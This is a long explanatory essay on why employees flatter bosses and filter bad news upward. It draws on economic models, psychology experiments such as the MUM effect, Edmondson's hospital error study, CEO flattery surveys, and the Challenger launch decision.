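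De Bettignies and Zabojnik offer a more innocent explanation, that bosses explain their views to save their staff time. We could tell the two explanations apart by looking at how a boss treats an employee who then disagrees and has good evidence. Hanson's manager would hold the disagreement against the employee, while De Bettignies and Zabojnik's would be glad of it.

Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that bosses can judge an employee's methods as well as her answer, such as how hard she works and what she takes into account. Hanson replied that the basic problem remains. In the worked example, checking the analyst's methods would reduce the problem but not remove it. If checking cut the variance of the manager's own error from 1 to 0.25, her finding would get 80% of the weight it deserves in her report instead of 50%. Another reader suggested prediction markets or prizes, which pay people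 once the answer is known, so they help only when it eventually becomes known.

### Several judges

If three managers with independent errors decide the bonus, and the analyst can guess only one manager's view, the weights that earn her the most become 0.33 on her finding and 0.33 on the guess. With ten managers they are 0.38 and 0.24, close to the honest 0.4 and 0.2. This supports having a committee evaluate employees, as Nyman and Cummins also suggest.

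A committee helps because the analyst can't guess most of its members' views. If she can guess all three managers' views as well as she could guess a single boss's, her finding gets half the weight it deserves, as it would with one boss. If the members agree on an opinion before the reviews and make it known, she has only one view to match.

### A boss who wants to be corrected

The manager in Prendergast's model already wants to hear when he is wrong, but he can't tell a correction from a mistake. Encouraging people to speak up therefore doesn't change which reports he rewards. If he rewarded disagreement itself, the analyst would shade her report away from his view, and he would still be paying her to take his opinion into account.

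A reader of Overcoming Bias proposed that a boss announce a fake opinion and fire everyone who agrees. Hanson answered that few bosses do this because they don't want to fire their yes-men. The test would also catch honest people. An honest analyst who finds −1 and doesn't know her boss's view reports −0.5. If she believes he thinks +2, her honest report rises to 0, because she assumes he knows something. A boss can fairly suspect someone who drops her own finding, but not someone who only moves a little toward his view.

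Some people disagree because it makes them look good. Kim and Ryu show in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the employee knows how accurate his information is, defying an instruction can signal ability. Someone who trusts his evidence has less reason to give way, so his defiance may suggest to others that the evidence is good. Another of Hanson's readers said that where he had worked it was more fashionable to disagree with management, and guessed that this was more common in engineering.

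An adviser can pander even to a boss who wants nearly the same thing. In *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), Che, Dessein and Kartik study an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a boss who can also reject them all. The adviser ranks the projects as the boss does, but doesn't care what the boss gains by rejecting them. When that gain is moderate, the adviser leans toward projects the boss will accept more readily, sometimes even when another would be better for both. If the analyst favours an unfamiliar project that her manager might turn down, she may recommend a more conventional one to be sure that he funds something.

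## Why does bad news fail to travel upward?

In Prendergast's model, a yes-man benefits from agreeing with his boss whether the boss is an optimist or a pessimist, so he would exaggerate bad news to a pessimist. In studies of real organizations, however, employees hold back bad news more than good. Leaving out, delaying or softening unwelcome information as it passes to superiors is called upward filtering.

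### Silence, delay, softening and false reports

Suppose the analyst thought the forecast too high because she knew two large customers had not renewed their contracts. She could say nothing, wait until her review was over the following week to tell her manager, or tell him straight away that renewals were "a little behind plan". She could also enter both customers as renewed, but that would be a false report, which goes beyond filtering in the strict sense. Filtering can easily become false reporting, though. If three people in turn each soften a figure slightly, the result can be as wrong as if one person had lied.

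*Barriers to Effective Communication*, part of a management textbook, defines filtering more widely to include telling the boss whatever he seems to want to hear, which would also cover opinion conformity. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates flattery and agreement, which are things an employee does, from filtering, which is mostly a matter of leaving information out.

Leaving out the bad news has advantages for her. In the calculation that Tulips drew up, her chance of being caught is small at first, because a missing warning looks the same as having nothing to report. Her discomfort is small too, since she has told no lie and can say that she was still checking. Silence also eases Jones's dilemma, because an employee's dependence on her manager makes her compliments suspicious but doesn't make her silence easier to notice. The trouble comes later, if he learns about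 the customers and asks when she knew.

People usually flatter to gain something and hold back bad news to stay out of trouble, so most filtering is protective in Jones's sense. They do both because someone else controls their rewards. The analyst would probably mention the lost customers without hesitation to a friend in another department, who has no such control.

Companies sometimes teach employees to soften bad news. In 2014 American regulators published a 2008 General Motors training presentation that advised staff to write "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". By then GM was recalling cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the air bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* reported at least 13 deaths blamed on the switch. GM was probably worried about lawsuits,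 in which lawyers can demand internal documents, but managers who read the reports got the same mild words.

### Reluctance to carry bad news

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have no boss to fear. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes their experiment. People who thought they were there to compare deodorants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should ring home at once. One group heard that there was very good news for him, the other that there was very bad news. Lester then walked in. Nine people in the good-news group gave him the whole message immediately, but only two in the bad-news group did. The others in the bad-news group tended to take longer, or told him to ring home without mentioning what kind of news it was.

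Workers delay bad news even when delivering it is part of their job. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) cites a 1971 study of an agency for disabled people, whose staff took longer to notify applicants who were refused aid than those who were granted it.

Psychologists disagree about why people hold back bad news. Messengers may dread upsetting the other person, or they may worry about how they will look. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested these explanations in the 1980s by asking people to give test-takers their results. Participants who thought the test-taker was watching from behind a two-way mirror took much longer to deliver bad results than good ones. Those who believed they were out of sight delivered both equally quickly, which suggests that the hesitation was partly for show.

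Other results don't fit that explanation. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. When the message was important, finders in every city except Madrid returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news. They had little reason to worry about impressing a stranger they would never meet.

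Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to tell averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of being blamed (standardized coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12). But a friend doesn't control the students' pay, so these students had less to fear than an employee giving a superior bad news would.

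People may also be quick to share good news. In an experiment in his 2008 thesis, Dibble had 114 participants give or receive high, medium or low test scores. The delay before the messenger spoke grew steadily from high to medium to low scores. A manager may therefore hear good news early as well as bad news late.

### Disliking the messenger

People who deliver bad news have some reason to worry about being disliked for it. Across eleven experiments, *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) found that people dislike the bearers of bad news even when those bearers are plainly innocent. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of the designs. In one, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a colleague read it out. Participants who lost liked the colleague less than those who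 won. In another, participants imagined getting a biopsy result from one nurse while a second nurse waited to book the follow-up appointment. When the result was bad, they disliked the nurse who delivered it but not the second nurse.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people look for somebody behind an unlucky event. Some participants guessed whether the next day's main headline in the *Wall Street Journal* would contain an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the researcher who told them the result had been hoping they would lose.

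John and colleagues also found that unexpected bad news made people dislike the messenger more. This is a problem for managers, because the news they don't expect is the news they most need. Hearing that the two customers have left changes a manager's plans much more if he was counting on them than if he already feared losing them, but he will also dislike the analyst more for telling him. Because supervisors' ratings depend partly on liking, the warning could lower her rating by roughly as much as a compliment raises a flatterer's.

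However, the experiments measured how much people liked a messenger after a brief encounter, which many participants only imagined. Recipients disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well, and a manager has months to learn whether his staff mean well.

### Ambition and trust

In a 1962 study, William Read looked at 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors in three large industrial firms. Both members of each pair judged how difficult various problems were for the subordinate, and Read treated agreement between them as a sign that the subordinate had communicated accurately. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed (a correlation of −0.41). Trust in the superior weakened this pattern but did not remove it.

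Agreement is an indirect measure of honesty, because a superior may have heard all about a problem and thought it trivial. Ambitious managers may also have taken on different kinds of work that their bosses understood less well.

In 1974 Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly used questionnaires to test three possible reasons for poor upward communication: lack of trust, the superior's influence over the subordinate's career, and the subordinate's ambition. Trust mattered most, and the evidence for ambition was weaker than Read's results had suggested. O'Reilly and Roberts also ran three laboratory experiments that year in which participants chose what to pass on within an invented organization. Participants passed more favourable than unfavourable information to a superior, and they held back more when they didn't trust the recipient. Later work by O'Reilly and colleagues, quoted in Tourish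 and Robson's *Critical upward feedback in organisations* (2003), concluded that distrustful subordinates will suppress bad news even when they know it would be useful.

Fulk and Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a large public utility in 1986, from clerks to managers. According to The Decision Lab, employees who trusted their supervisor and felt supported distorted information less, while those unsure what their job required distorted it more. Ill-defined jobs seem to encourage employees to filter information, just as they encourage ingratiation.

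Ambition still plays some part. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) draws together 14 studies of how people report on software and other computing projects. In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, those with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport. The evidence that employees hide more from bosses they distrust is more consistent, though nearly all of it comes from questionnaires. An employee who has been hiding things may say she distrusts her boss because that makes the hiding easier to justify.

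### What employees say about keeping quiet

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 34 of 40 interviewees said they had kept an important concern from their boss. Writers on management often generalize this to 85% of employees. But the interviewees were all taking part-time management classes at one American university, and they had volunteered for a study described to them as being about when people speak to those above them. Even for a random sample of 40, the margin of error would run from about 70% to 93%. The question also covered any occasion in their current organization, so a single instance in years of work was enough to count. About half of the interviewees said they generally felt comfortable speaking up.

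The interviews are better evidence about reasons than about frequency. Interviewees could give more than one.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Others would label them a complainer or troublemaker | 30% |
| It would damage a working relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would lose their job or a promotion, or suffer some other punishment | 22.5% |
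| It would hurt or embarrass someone else | 20% |

Few of these employees expected to lose their jobs over one remark. They worried that if they became known for complaining, colleagues would gradually stop telling them things, then become less willing to help, and they would end up doing their jobs badly. A woman at a consulting firm said she feared becoming an outcast, not missing a promotion. One man said that being told to shut up after he raised a concern about company policy had turned him into a "yes man", so people who learn to stay silent can also start agreeing with their superiors.

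Interviewees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35%). Senior managers would presumably like to know about both.

Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought their colleagues also knew about the problem and weren't mentioning it. Morrison and Milliken had described this in 2000 as organizational silence, in which most employees know of a problem but hardly anyone tells senior management. In their theory, it starts with managers who fear criticism, believe employees are self-interested and see agreement as a sign of a healthy organization. These managers make decisions themselves and give staff few ways to give feedback. Employees compare notes, watch what happens to anyone who objects, and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

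A problem may go unreported because everybody knows about it. In a 2019 study by Insiya Hussain and colleagues, employees were less likely to raise an issue when they thought their colleagues also knew about it, because each felt less need to be the one who spoke.

Some rules about speaking up don't come from the present boss at all. In a 2011 paper James Detert and Amy Edmondson called them implicit voice theories, meaning beliefs about speaking to superiors that people take for granted and rarely test. They identified five:

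- the boss will take a criticism of the current system as a criticism of himself;
- nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution;
- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others;
- speaking up harms one's career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly kept quiet more than their personality and circumstances alone would predict. If the analyst learned at her last job never to contradict a manager in a meeting, she will probably bring the habit with her, and her new manager may never find out that she would have told him the truth if he had asked in private.

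More recent researchers separate keeping quiet from speaking up, which earlier researchers often treated as opposites. In 2021 Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan found that silence depends more on how safe employees feel, while speaking up depends more on whether they think they can make a difference. Morrison's 2023 review also discusses the distinction. A manager whose staff offer plenty of ideas may therefore still not hear their bad news.

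### Eight hospital units

If employees hide problems, a record of few problems can mean either that they work well or that they conceal their mistakes. Edmondson (1996) ran into this difficulty by accident in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer errors in giving drugs to patients. Over six months, trained investigators recorded these errors in eight units at two hospitals by reading charts, making daily visits and collecting confidential reports. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days.

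Units that rated their nurse manager more highly had more errors on record. Detected error rates correlated at 0.74 with staff ratings of the manager's coaching and at 0.76 with their ratings of the unit's performance. Edmondson's explanation was that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them.

If one hospital unit makes 20 errors and reports 90% of them, while another makes 25 and reports 20%, the first will have 18 errors on record and the second will have 5. A hospital that rewarded units for low recorded error rates would reward the second, which is more dangerous and more secretive.

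Several details support Edmondson's interpretation. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but at 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts, which don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. Drug reactions that nobody could have prevented were unrelated to leadership. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error data, interviewed and observed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place.

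In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Managers in open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Edmondson also admitted that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The open units may have made fewer errors, or just as many, so the data show only that the recorded number of errors was a poor guide to the actual number.

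### Status reports on software projects

Software projects are a good place to study filtering because managers report on them regularly, often with a colour rating, and the reports can later be checked against whether the software works. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed 56 experienced project managers and found that they biased 60% of their reports. Optimistic bias was about twice as common as pessimistic bias, so roughly four reports in ten made the project look better than the manager thought it was.

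The other two in ten made the project look worse. A manager may do this to get a bigger budget or to take credit for a rescue. Pessimistic reports can be right by accident, since managers tend to overrate their projects' health. Snow and colleagues estimated that only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate, all because a pessimistic slant had cancelled out the manager's honest overestimate.

*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) distinguishes honest mistakes (error) from slanted reporting (bias). If a project is in serious trouble (red), its manager may believe that it has minor problems (amber) and report that all is well (green). The manager filters out bad news only by changing amber to green. An executive who punishes every manager whose project turns out worse than reported will therefore punish some who reported what they believed.

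The 14 studies that Keil and colleagues drew on suggest that project managers are more likely to slant their reports toward optimism when the executive in charge has more power over their careers. Managers were also less willing to be truthful about a project that a senior executive had championed for a long time. One interviewee said that telling the executive to stop such a project would be "career suicide". Companies often put a senior executive in charge of a project to help it along, but this may make its reports less reliable.

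Employees were also less likely to report a potential problem if they thought that they had caused it or that there was still time to fix it. Delay can seem reasonable to them because many problems do get solved before anyone above needs to know. The rest reach the boss late, when they are harder to fix.

Culture also matters, though not always in the same direction. Americans became more willing to report bad news when there was an outside supplier to blame, but South Koreans did not. In a comparison of 162 professionals in the United States with 192 in Singapore, the Americans responded more strongly to the atmosphere at work and to promised rewards for accurate reporting.

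### A warning on its way through five levels

Filtering compounds in a large organization because each level works from what the level below has passed on. If every level passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, only about 33% (0.8⁵) reaches the top after five levels, without anyone having to do anything very bad.

| Share each level passes on | After 1 level | After 3 levels | After 5 levels |
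|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

If half of the news in a company is bad, and each level passes on 95% of good news but only 80% of bad news, the company will look healthier from above than it is. After five levels, only about 30% of the news that reaches the top will be bad. Softening has a similar effect. If managers at each level describe a problem as a fifth less serious than they were told, a problem that deserves nine out of ten for seriousness will be reported as about a three after five levels.

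Some loss of information is unavoidable as reports move upward. If every manager has six subordinates, there are 7,776 people five levels below the chief executive, who cannot hear one item from each of them. Managers therefore have to summarize, but they are filtering when they drop an item because it is unwelcome rather than unimportant.

Filtering is too uneven for a chief executive to correct for it with a fixed multiplier. If he knew that each of five levels passed on exactly 80% of bad news, he could multiply what reached him by three. But filtering differed greatly between Edmondson's units within the same hospitals, and one frightened manager can cut off everyone below him. If four levels pass on 95% and the fifth passes on 10%, only 8% gets through, compared with 29% if all five passed on the average of 78%.

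The rate also depends on the kind of news. A factory fire will reach the top even if people would rather hide it, while a slow decline in renewals may not. Several people may know of the same problem, and three independent reporting chains that each deliver a third of bad news would together deliver about 70%. But the chains may not be independent, because people who have learned the same rules about speaking up tend to keep quiet about the same things.

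The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1986 that managers in a taller hierarchy might pass on more doubtful proposals, because their superiors will check them again. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested this with 9,765 proposals for new products and processes at a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. Middle managers read each proposal and decided whether to send it to their global superiors. They passed on fewer in business units with steeper hierarchies, the opposite of the prediction. When managers judged whether an idea was useful in their own region, where they and their peers had the final say, the steepness of the hierarchy made no difference.

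The company had only three main business units, and although Reitzig and Maciejovsky accounted for their size, some other difference between them could explain the result. The proposals were also ideas rather than bad news. In their laboratory experiments, participants passed on far fewer ideas when they felt they had little control over what happened next, while fear of criticism for a bad idea played only a small part. Similarly, a quarter of Milliken's interviewees kept quiet because they thought speaking up would make no difference.

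### Bosses who don't take in the warnings they get

Managers are often unaware of how little criticism they hear. Tourish and Robson surveyed 146 staff at a European health care organization with 3,500 employees, and interviewed some in depth. Staff rarely gave senior managers informal feedback, and what they gave was too positive. The senior managers thought they received much more feedback than they did, and would not accept that it might be distorted. The study covered only one organization, which was being reorganized at the time. The chief executive's written invitation to take part may have made staff more cautious, but cautious staff would be more likely to hold back criticism than to make it up.

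Tourish and Robson cite a 1996 study by Baron that may explain the managers' confidence. Managers and their subordinates agreed on how much positive feedback passed upward, but the managers remembered many more instances of negative feedback than their subordinates did. Criticism stands out, so managers may overestimate how much of it they hear.

Some warnings reach the top but have no effect. Keil and colleagues studied three Canadian computing projects that failed and found that staff had told powerful decision-makers about the problems beforehand. In an experiment with 60 students, the messenger's apparent credibility affected whether participants thought a negative report was relevant. A follow-up study found that people were more likely to ignore a messenger whose job, unlike an auditor's or risk manager's, did not officially include reporting problems. But auditors told the researchers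 that executives played down their reports too.

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, was close to unusable for many people when it opened in October 2013. An outside consulting firm had warned of many of the problems in late March, and some senior White House officials had heard its findings in April. Yet lawmakers said they had been told as late as September that the project was on track.

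## What happens to leaders who are flattered and hear little bad news?

Some warnings reach leaders but change nothing, as happened in the failed Canadian computing projects. Flattery may be one reason, because a leader who keeps hearing that his judgement is excellent has less cause to question it when results turn bad.

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set Up for a Fall*, tested this idea on the chief executives of American companies between 2001 and 2007. They expected praise from other business leaders to be especially persuasive because it comes from people who should be able to judge. The listener recalls past successes that fit the compliment, and if several colleagues have said the same, he assumes the opinion is widely shared. One manager told the researchers that he had congratulated a chief executive on leading his company through a rough patch, without mentioning that the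 company may have recovered because the whole industry was recovering.

### Measuring flattery and overconfidence

In January 2001 Park and colleagues sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 public companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. The researchers also wrote to 7,683 directors and top managers who dealt with those chief executives, and 3,135 replied. Most of these possible flatterers worked at other companies, but they might want the chief executive's recommendation for a board seat.

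Six questions measured flattery and opinion conformity over the past twelve months. On average, respondents said they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times, and had agreed with him on strategy without fully sharing his view 3.31 times. These questions are better than the ones Westphal and Stern used in 2006, some of which counted managers as ingratiating if they simply didn't challenge the boss.

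As a check, the researchers asked the chief executives how often the same people had complimented them, without mentioning exaggeration. Their answers closely matched the managers' own, with an average kappa of 0.84. This is a little odd, because sincere compliments should have made the chief executives' counts higher. Either nearly all the praise was exaggerated, or many managers counted every compliment they had given.

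Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking each chief executive to compare his strategic judgement and leadership with those of his peers, on a six-step scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". His colleagues rated him on the same scale. If he put himself on the fifth step and they put him on the fourth on average, his overconfidence was one step. The researchers measured change of strategy from company accounts, looking at how much the company's debt, its range of businesses and its spending on things like advertising, research and equipment shifted over the next two years.

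### From high status to dismissal

Chief executives with more social status, such as seats on several boards, a degree from an elite university and membership of exclusive clubs, received more flattery. The effect was stronger when the people around them had less status. Flattered chief executives were more overconfident, and overconfident ones changed their strategy less after poor results. Park and colleagues report these correlations:

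| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Status and flattery received | 0.31 |
| Flattery received and overconfidence | 0.24 |
| Overconfidence and later change of strategy | −0.26 |
| Flattery received and later change of strategy | −0.29 |

Each of these is modest. Flattery explains about 6% of the variation in chief executives' overconfidence, so other factors explain most of it.

Companies that changed strategy less did worse relative to their competitors two years later, and boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executives of companies that did badly. Park and colleagues identified dismissals by asking outside directors whether a departure had been forced and by checking press reports. Among companies whose performance was at least one standard deviation below average, a chief executive who received one standard deviation more flattery than average was 64% more likely to be dismissed.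 This is a relative increase, like the 64% for board seats. The statistical evidence for the full sequence from flattery to dismissal is much weaker than the evidence for its early steps.

High status protected chief executives from dismissal, but less so when their companies did badly. The flattery that high status attracts may therefore be part of the reason a chief executive loses that status.

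### Bad news that arrived

Park et al. found that chief executives who received more flattery heard just as much negative information as those who received less. They asked both the chief executives and their colleagues how often the colleagues had given the chief executive negative information about the company's results, its competitors, the progress of its strategy and what outsiders thought of it.

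In this sample, then, flattery and upward filtering did not go together. Flattered chief executives heard that results were poor but apparently still didn't think their strategy was the cause. If the analyst's manager learned in June that sales were 10% below his forecast, he could accept the number and blame the sales team.

However, the researchers counted how often people passed on bad news without measuring how bluntly they put it. They would count a director's remark that a competitor "might be worth watching" the same as a warning that it was about to take a third of the market. Most of the informants were also outsiders, who had less to fear from the chief executive than his own staff did.

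### What the surveys can't establish

Chief executives weren't randomly assigned to be flattered, so something else might have caused both the flattery and the failure to change. For example, an overconfident chief executive may be slow to change and may also invite flattery, since colleagues soon learn what he likes to hear. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out with 313 chief executives whose overconfidence they had measured a year earlier. Controlling for that earlier score or for narcissism made little difference to the results. Flatterers didn't single out weak leaders either, because flattery was unrelated to how colleagues rated the chief executive's ability.

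The correlations also suggest that overconfidence is only part of the explanation. If flattery reduced change only by making chief executives overconfident, its correlation with change would be about 0.24 × −0.26, or −0.06, but it is −0.29. The comparison is rough, because these correlations cover all the companies, while the theory is about those doing badly. Agreement may also discourage change more directly, since a chief executive whose colleagues all endorse the current plan has a reason to keep it, even if flattery hasn't made him overconfident.

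Overconfidence doesn't always make leaders cling to a plan. Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick found in 2007 that narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more, and more dramatically, than less narcissistic ones. Park and colleagues suggest that narcissists crave attention and approval more than most overconfident people do.

The researchers also left out chief executives who departed within three years of the survey. Those executives had received about as much flattery as the rest, but the 64% figure applies only to those who stayed. The study covers only American companies and comes from the same small group of researchers as the board studies.

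### Flatterers who resent the boss

Leaders can also be wrong about how much support they have. In 2017 Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald reported that top managers who flattered their chief executive more also resented him more and criticised him more to journalists. According to Quartz, they surveyed 3,895 pairs of chief executives and managers over three years.

Their explanation, in an article for the LSE, is that flattery is unpleasant for the flatterer because it involves some deceit, means admitting dependence on the boss, and suggests that the flatterer is getting ahead by politics instead of talent. Managers who would like to think of themselves as honest, independent and able then blame the chief executive for how they are behaving.

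The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* describes three kinds of negative comment that researchers counted when managers talked to reporters about their chief executive. Managers could praise him faintly, for example by saying that he had "a fairly good idea" of how to approach an acquisition, or they could give others the credit. Few complained about him directly, which was the least common kind. The researchers also had people code later press articles sentence by sentence, and coverage was more negative for chief executives whose managers admitted to such comments. This helps support the managers' accounts, since they may misremember what they told a reporter.

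The reported effects are large. A two-point rise in resentment was associated with about twice as much criticism. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, a short news report, gives the increase in resentment as 1.5 to 2 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in compliments. That is hard to believe as a simple average. Answers on such a scale can have a standard deviation of at most 2, so even the lower figure would require a correlation of at least 0.75 between compliments and resentment. Correlations that high are very rare in research on workplace behaviour, so the direction of the finding is more credible than its size.

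It is also uncertain whether flattery causes resentment. A manager who already resents his boss may flatter him more to hide it.

Flatterers' resentment of their chief executive seems to contradict Jones's "autistic conspiracy", in which flatterer and target both come away thinking that they get on well. The conditions that weakened the link between flattery and resentment may explain the difference. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Dark Side of Flattery*, by the editor of the journal that published the study, lists friendship with the chief executive, a similar background, good company results and receiving flattery from one's own subordinates. Friends of the boss probably mean most of what they say and have less to feel ashamed of. The same flattery left white men more resentful of a chief executive who was a woman or belonged to a racial minority. Managers who only watched a colleague flatter the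 boss tended to resent the boss too, especially if the colleague was rewarded.

The editor also mentions Albert Dunlap, the chief executive of the appliance maker Sunbeam, whom American regulators sued for accounting fraud in 2001. His managers were unusually quick to help the investigators. The story is suggestive, but nobody measured how much the managers had flattered him, and they may have helped the investigators to protect themselves.

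### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets had let hot gas leak through. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned that the rings stiffened in the cold and had advised against launching below 53°F. It was close to freezing that morning. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers had overruled the engineers.

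The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. He wrote in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The official responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. NASA eventually flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

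For the main engines alone, the estimates were:

| Who estimated | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rank doesn't explain all of this disagreement, since the two groups of engineers gave figures that differed by a factor of more than thirty. But the Marshall engineers reported to the managers, whose figure was over 300 times lower than theirs.

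Feynman (1987) described seeing the gap himself. He asked three engineers and their manager at Marshall to write down the chance that the engines would fail on a flight. The manager had just said that there was no such gap, because he had trained as an engineer. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, while the manager wrote that the chance could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. The accident may have made the engineers more pessimistic, but the safety official had argued for about 1 in 100 before it.

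Feynman thought that NASA's leaders had exaggerated how cheap and reliable the shuttle would be to win money from Congress, and then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties. If he was right, the leaders themselves encouraged their subordinates to hold back bad news. He admitted that many people had told him why the theory was wrong and that he couldn't remember their reasons. His appendix, reproduced by Laboratorium (2003), ends by suggesting that the managers might instead have sincerely believed their reliability figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

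Some of Feynman's evidence does look like filtering. Senior officials told the commission that they had not known about the problem with the seals, although Feynman had learned of it in a one-day briefing at another laboratory. Workers who assembled the boosters had noticed problems and had ideas for fixing them, but they had to report in writing, which many found hard. However, he found no such gap in the group responsible for the shuttle's computers, where engineers and managers talked freely and kept to their standards. As in Edmondson's hospital units, communication differed between groups in the same organization.

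### Vaughan's explanation

Social scientists at first explained the Challenger launch as a case of groupthink, in which members of a close group put harmony first and keep their doubts to themselves. According to Astronomy, this was the leading explanation until 1996, when the sociologist Diane Vaughan published a different one. She had set out to study misconduct, and the commission's report led her to expect managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she instead found, from records in the National Archives, that people had consistently followed NASA's procedures.

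Diane Vaughan called what happened before the Challenger disaster the "normalization of deviance". The O-rings were not supposed to burn at all. When they did, engineers examined the damage, made a repair and saw the next shuttle come home. After several rounds of this, a burnt ring had become an acceptable risk, and the launches could continue without engineers or managers concealing anything. On the eve of the launch the engineers did object, but they had too little data on cold weather to persuade people who had accepted the damage for years. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves, which can stop information from reaching the top even when nobody fears the boss.

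Feynman saw much the same pattern. On an earlier flight, gas had burned a third of a radius into a ring, and a test had shown that a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the burning showed the design had failed, and he compared NASA's reliance on past success to Russian roulette. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle mission. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe ones in a row was 79%, so NASA's good record was almost no evidence that the risk was as low as 1 in 100,000.

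They differ on whether the people at the top avoided the truth or shared an honest mistake with the people below. Vaughan's account fits the night before the launch better, because the engineers spoke up. Some had earlier written memos headed "HELP!". The Columbia disaster of 2003 also fits her account. Cameras had recorded foam hitting the shuttle at launch, and Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. Managers decided without adequate data that the damage would only need repair after landing, and turned them down. Columbia broke apart on its return.

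But her account doesn't exclude filtering. One Thiokol manager first backed his engineers, then changed his mind after a more senior executive at the company told him to put on his "management hat". The engineers did not change their minds, but Thiokol sent NASA, its customer, the manager's new recommendation. Normalization can also make filtering easier, since nobody feels obliged to tell a superior about damage that everyone regards as routine.

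The Challenger disaster shows that a clear warning can go unheeded, and that experts and their superiors can hold very different beliefs about the same machine. We can't tell how much of that difference came from silence, because the witnesses had reasons to shade their accounts. A senior official who hadn't known about the seals was less to blame than one who had, and the commission's chairman reminded his colleagues that the witnesses' careers depended on them. Investigators also study launches that end in disaster far more closely than others, so we don't know how often engineers objected before flights that went well, or how unusual that night was. No one measured flattery at NASA, so the case is evidence about bad news and how leaders receive it, but not about ingratiation.

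### Benefits to working relations

Ingratiation arguably does some good. Compliments and small favours make people easier to work with, and a manager who gets on well with his staff may give them more help and information in return. In Park and colleagues' surveys, chief executives who received more flattery did not hear less bad news, so a leader can be heavily flattered and still be told the facts.

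*Ingratiating with bosses for favourable performance ratings*, a study of Pakistani hospitality teams, provides the most direct evidence. It concludes that ingratiation creates a safer climate and encourages colleagues to help one another. If so, bad news should reach leaders more easily, since the more open hospital units Edmondson studied reported more of their errors.

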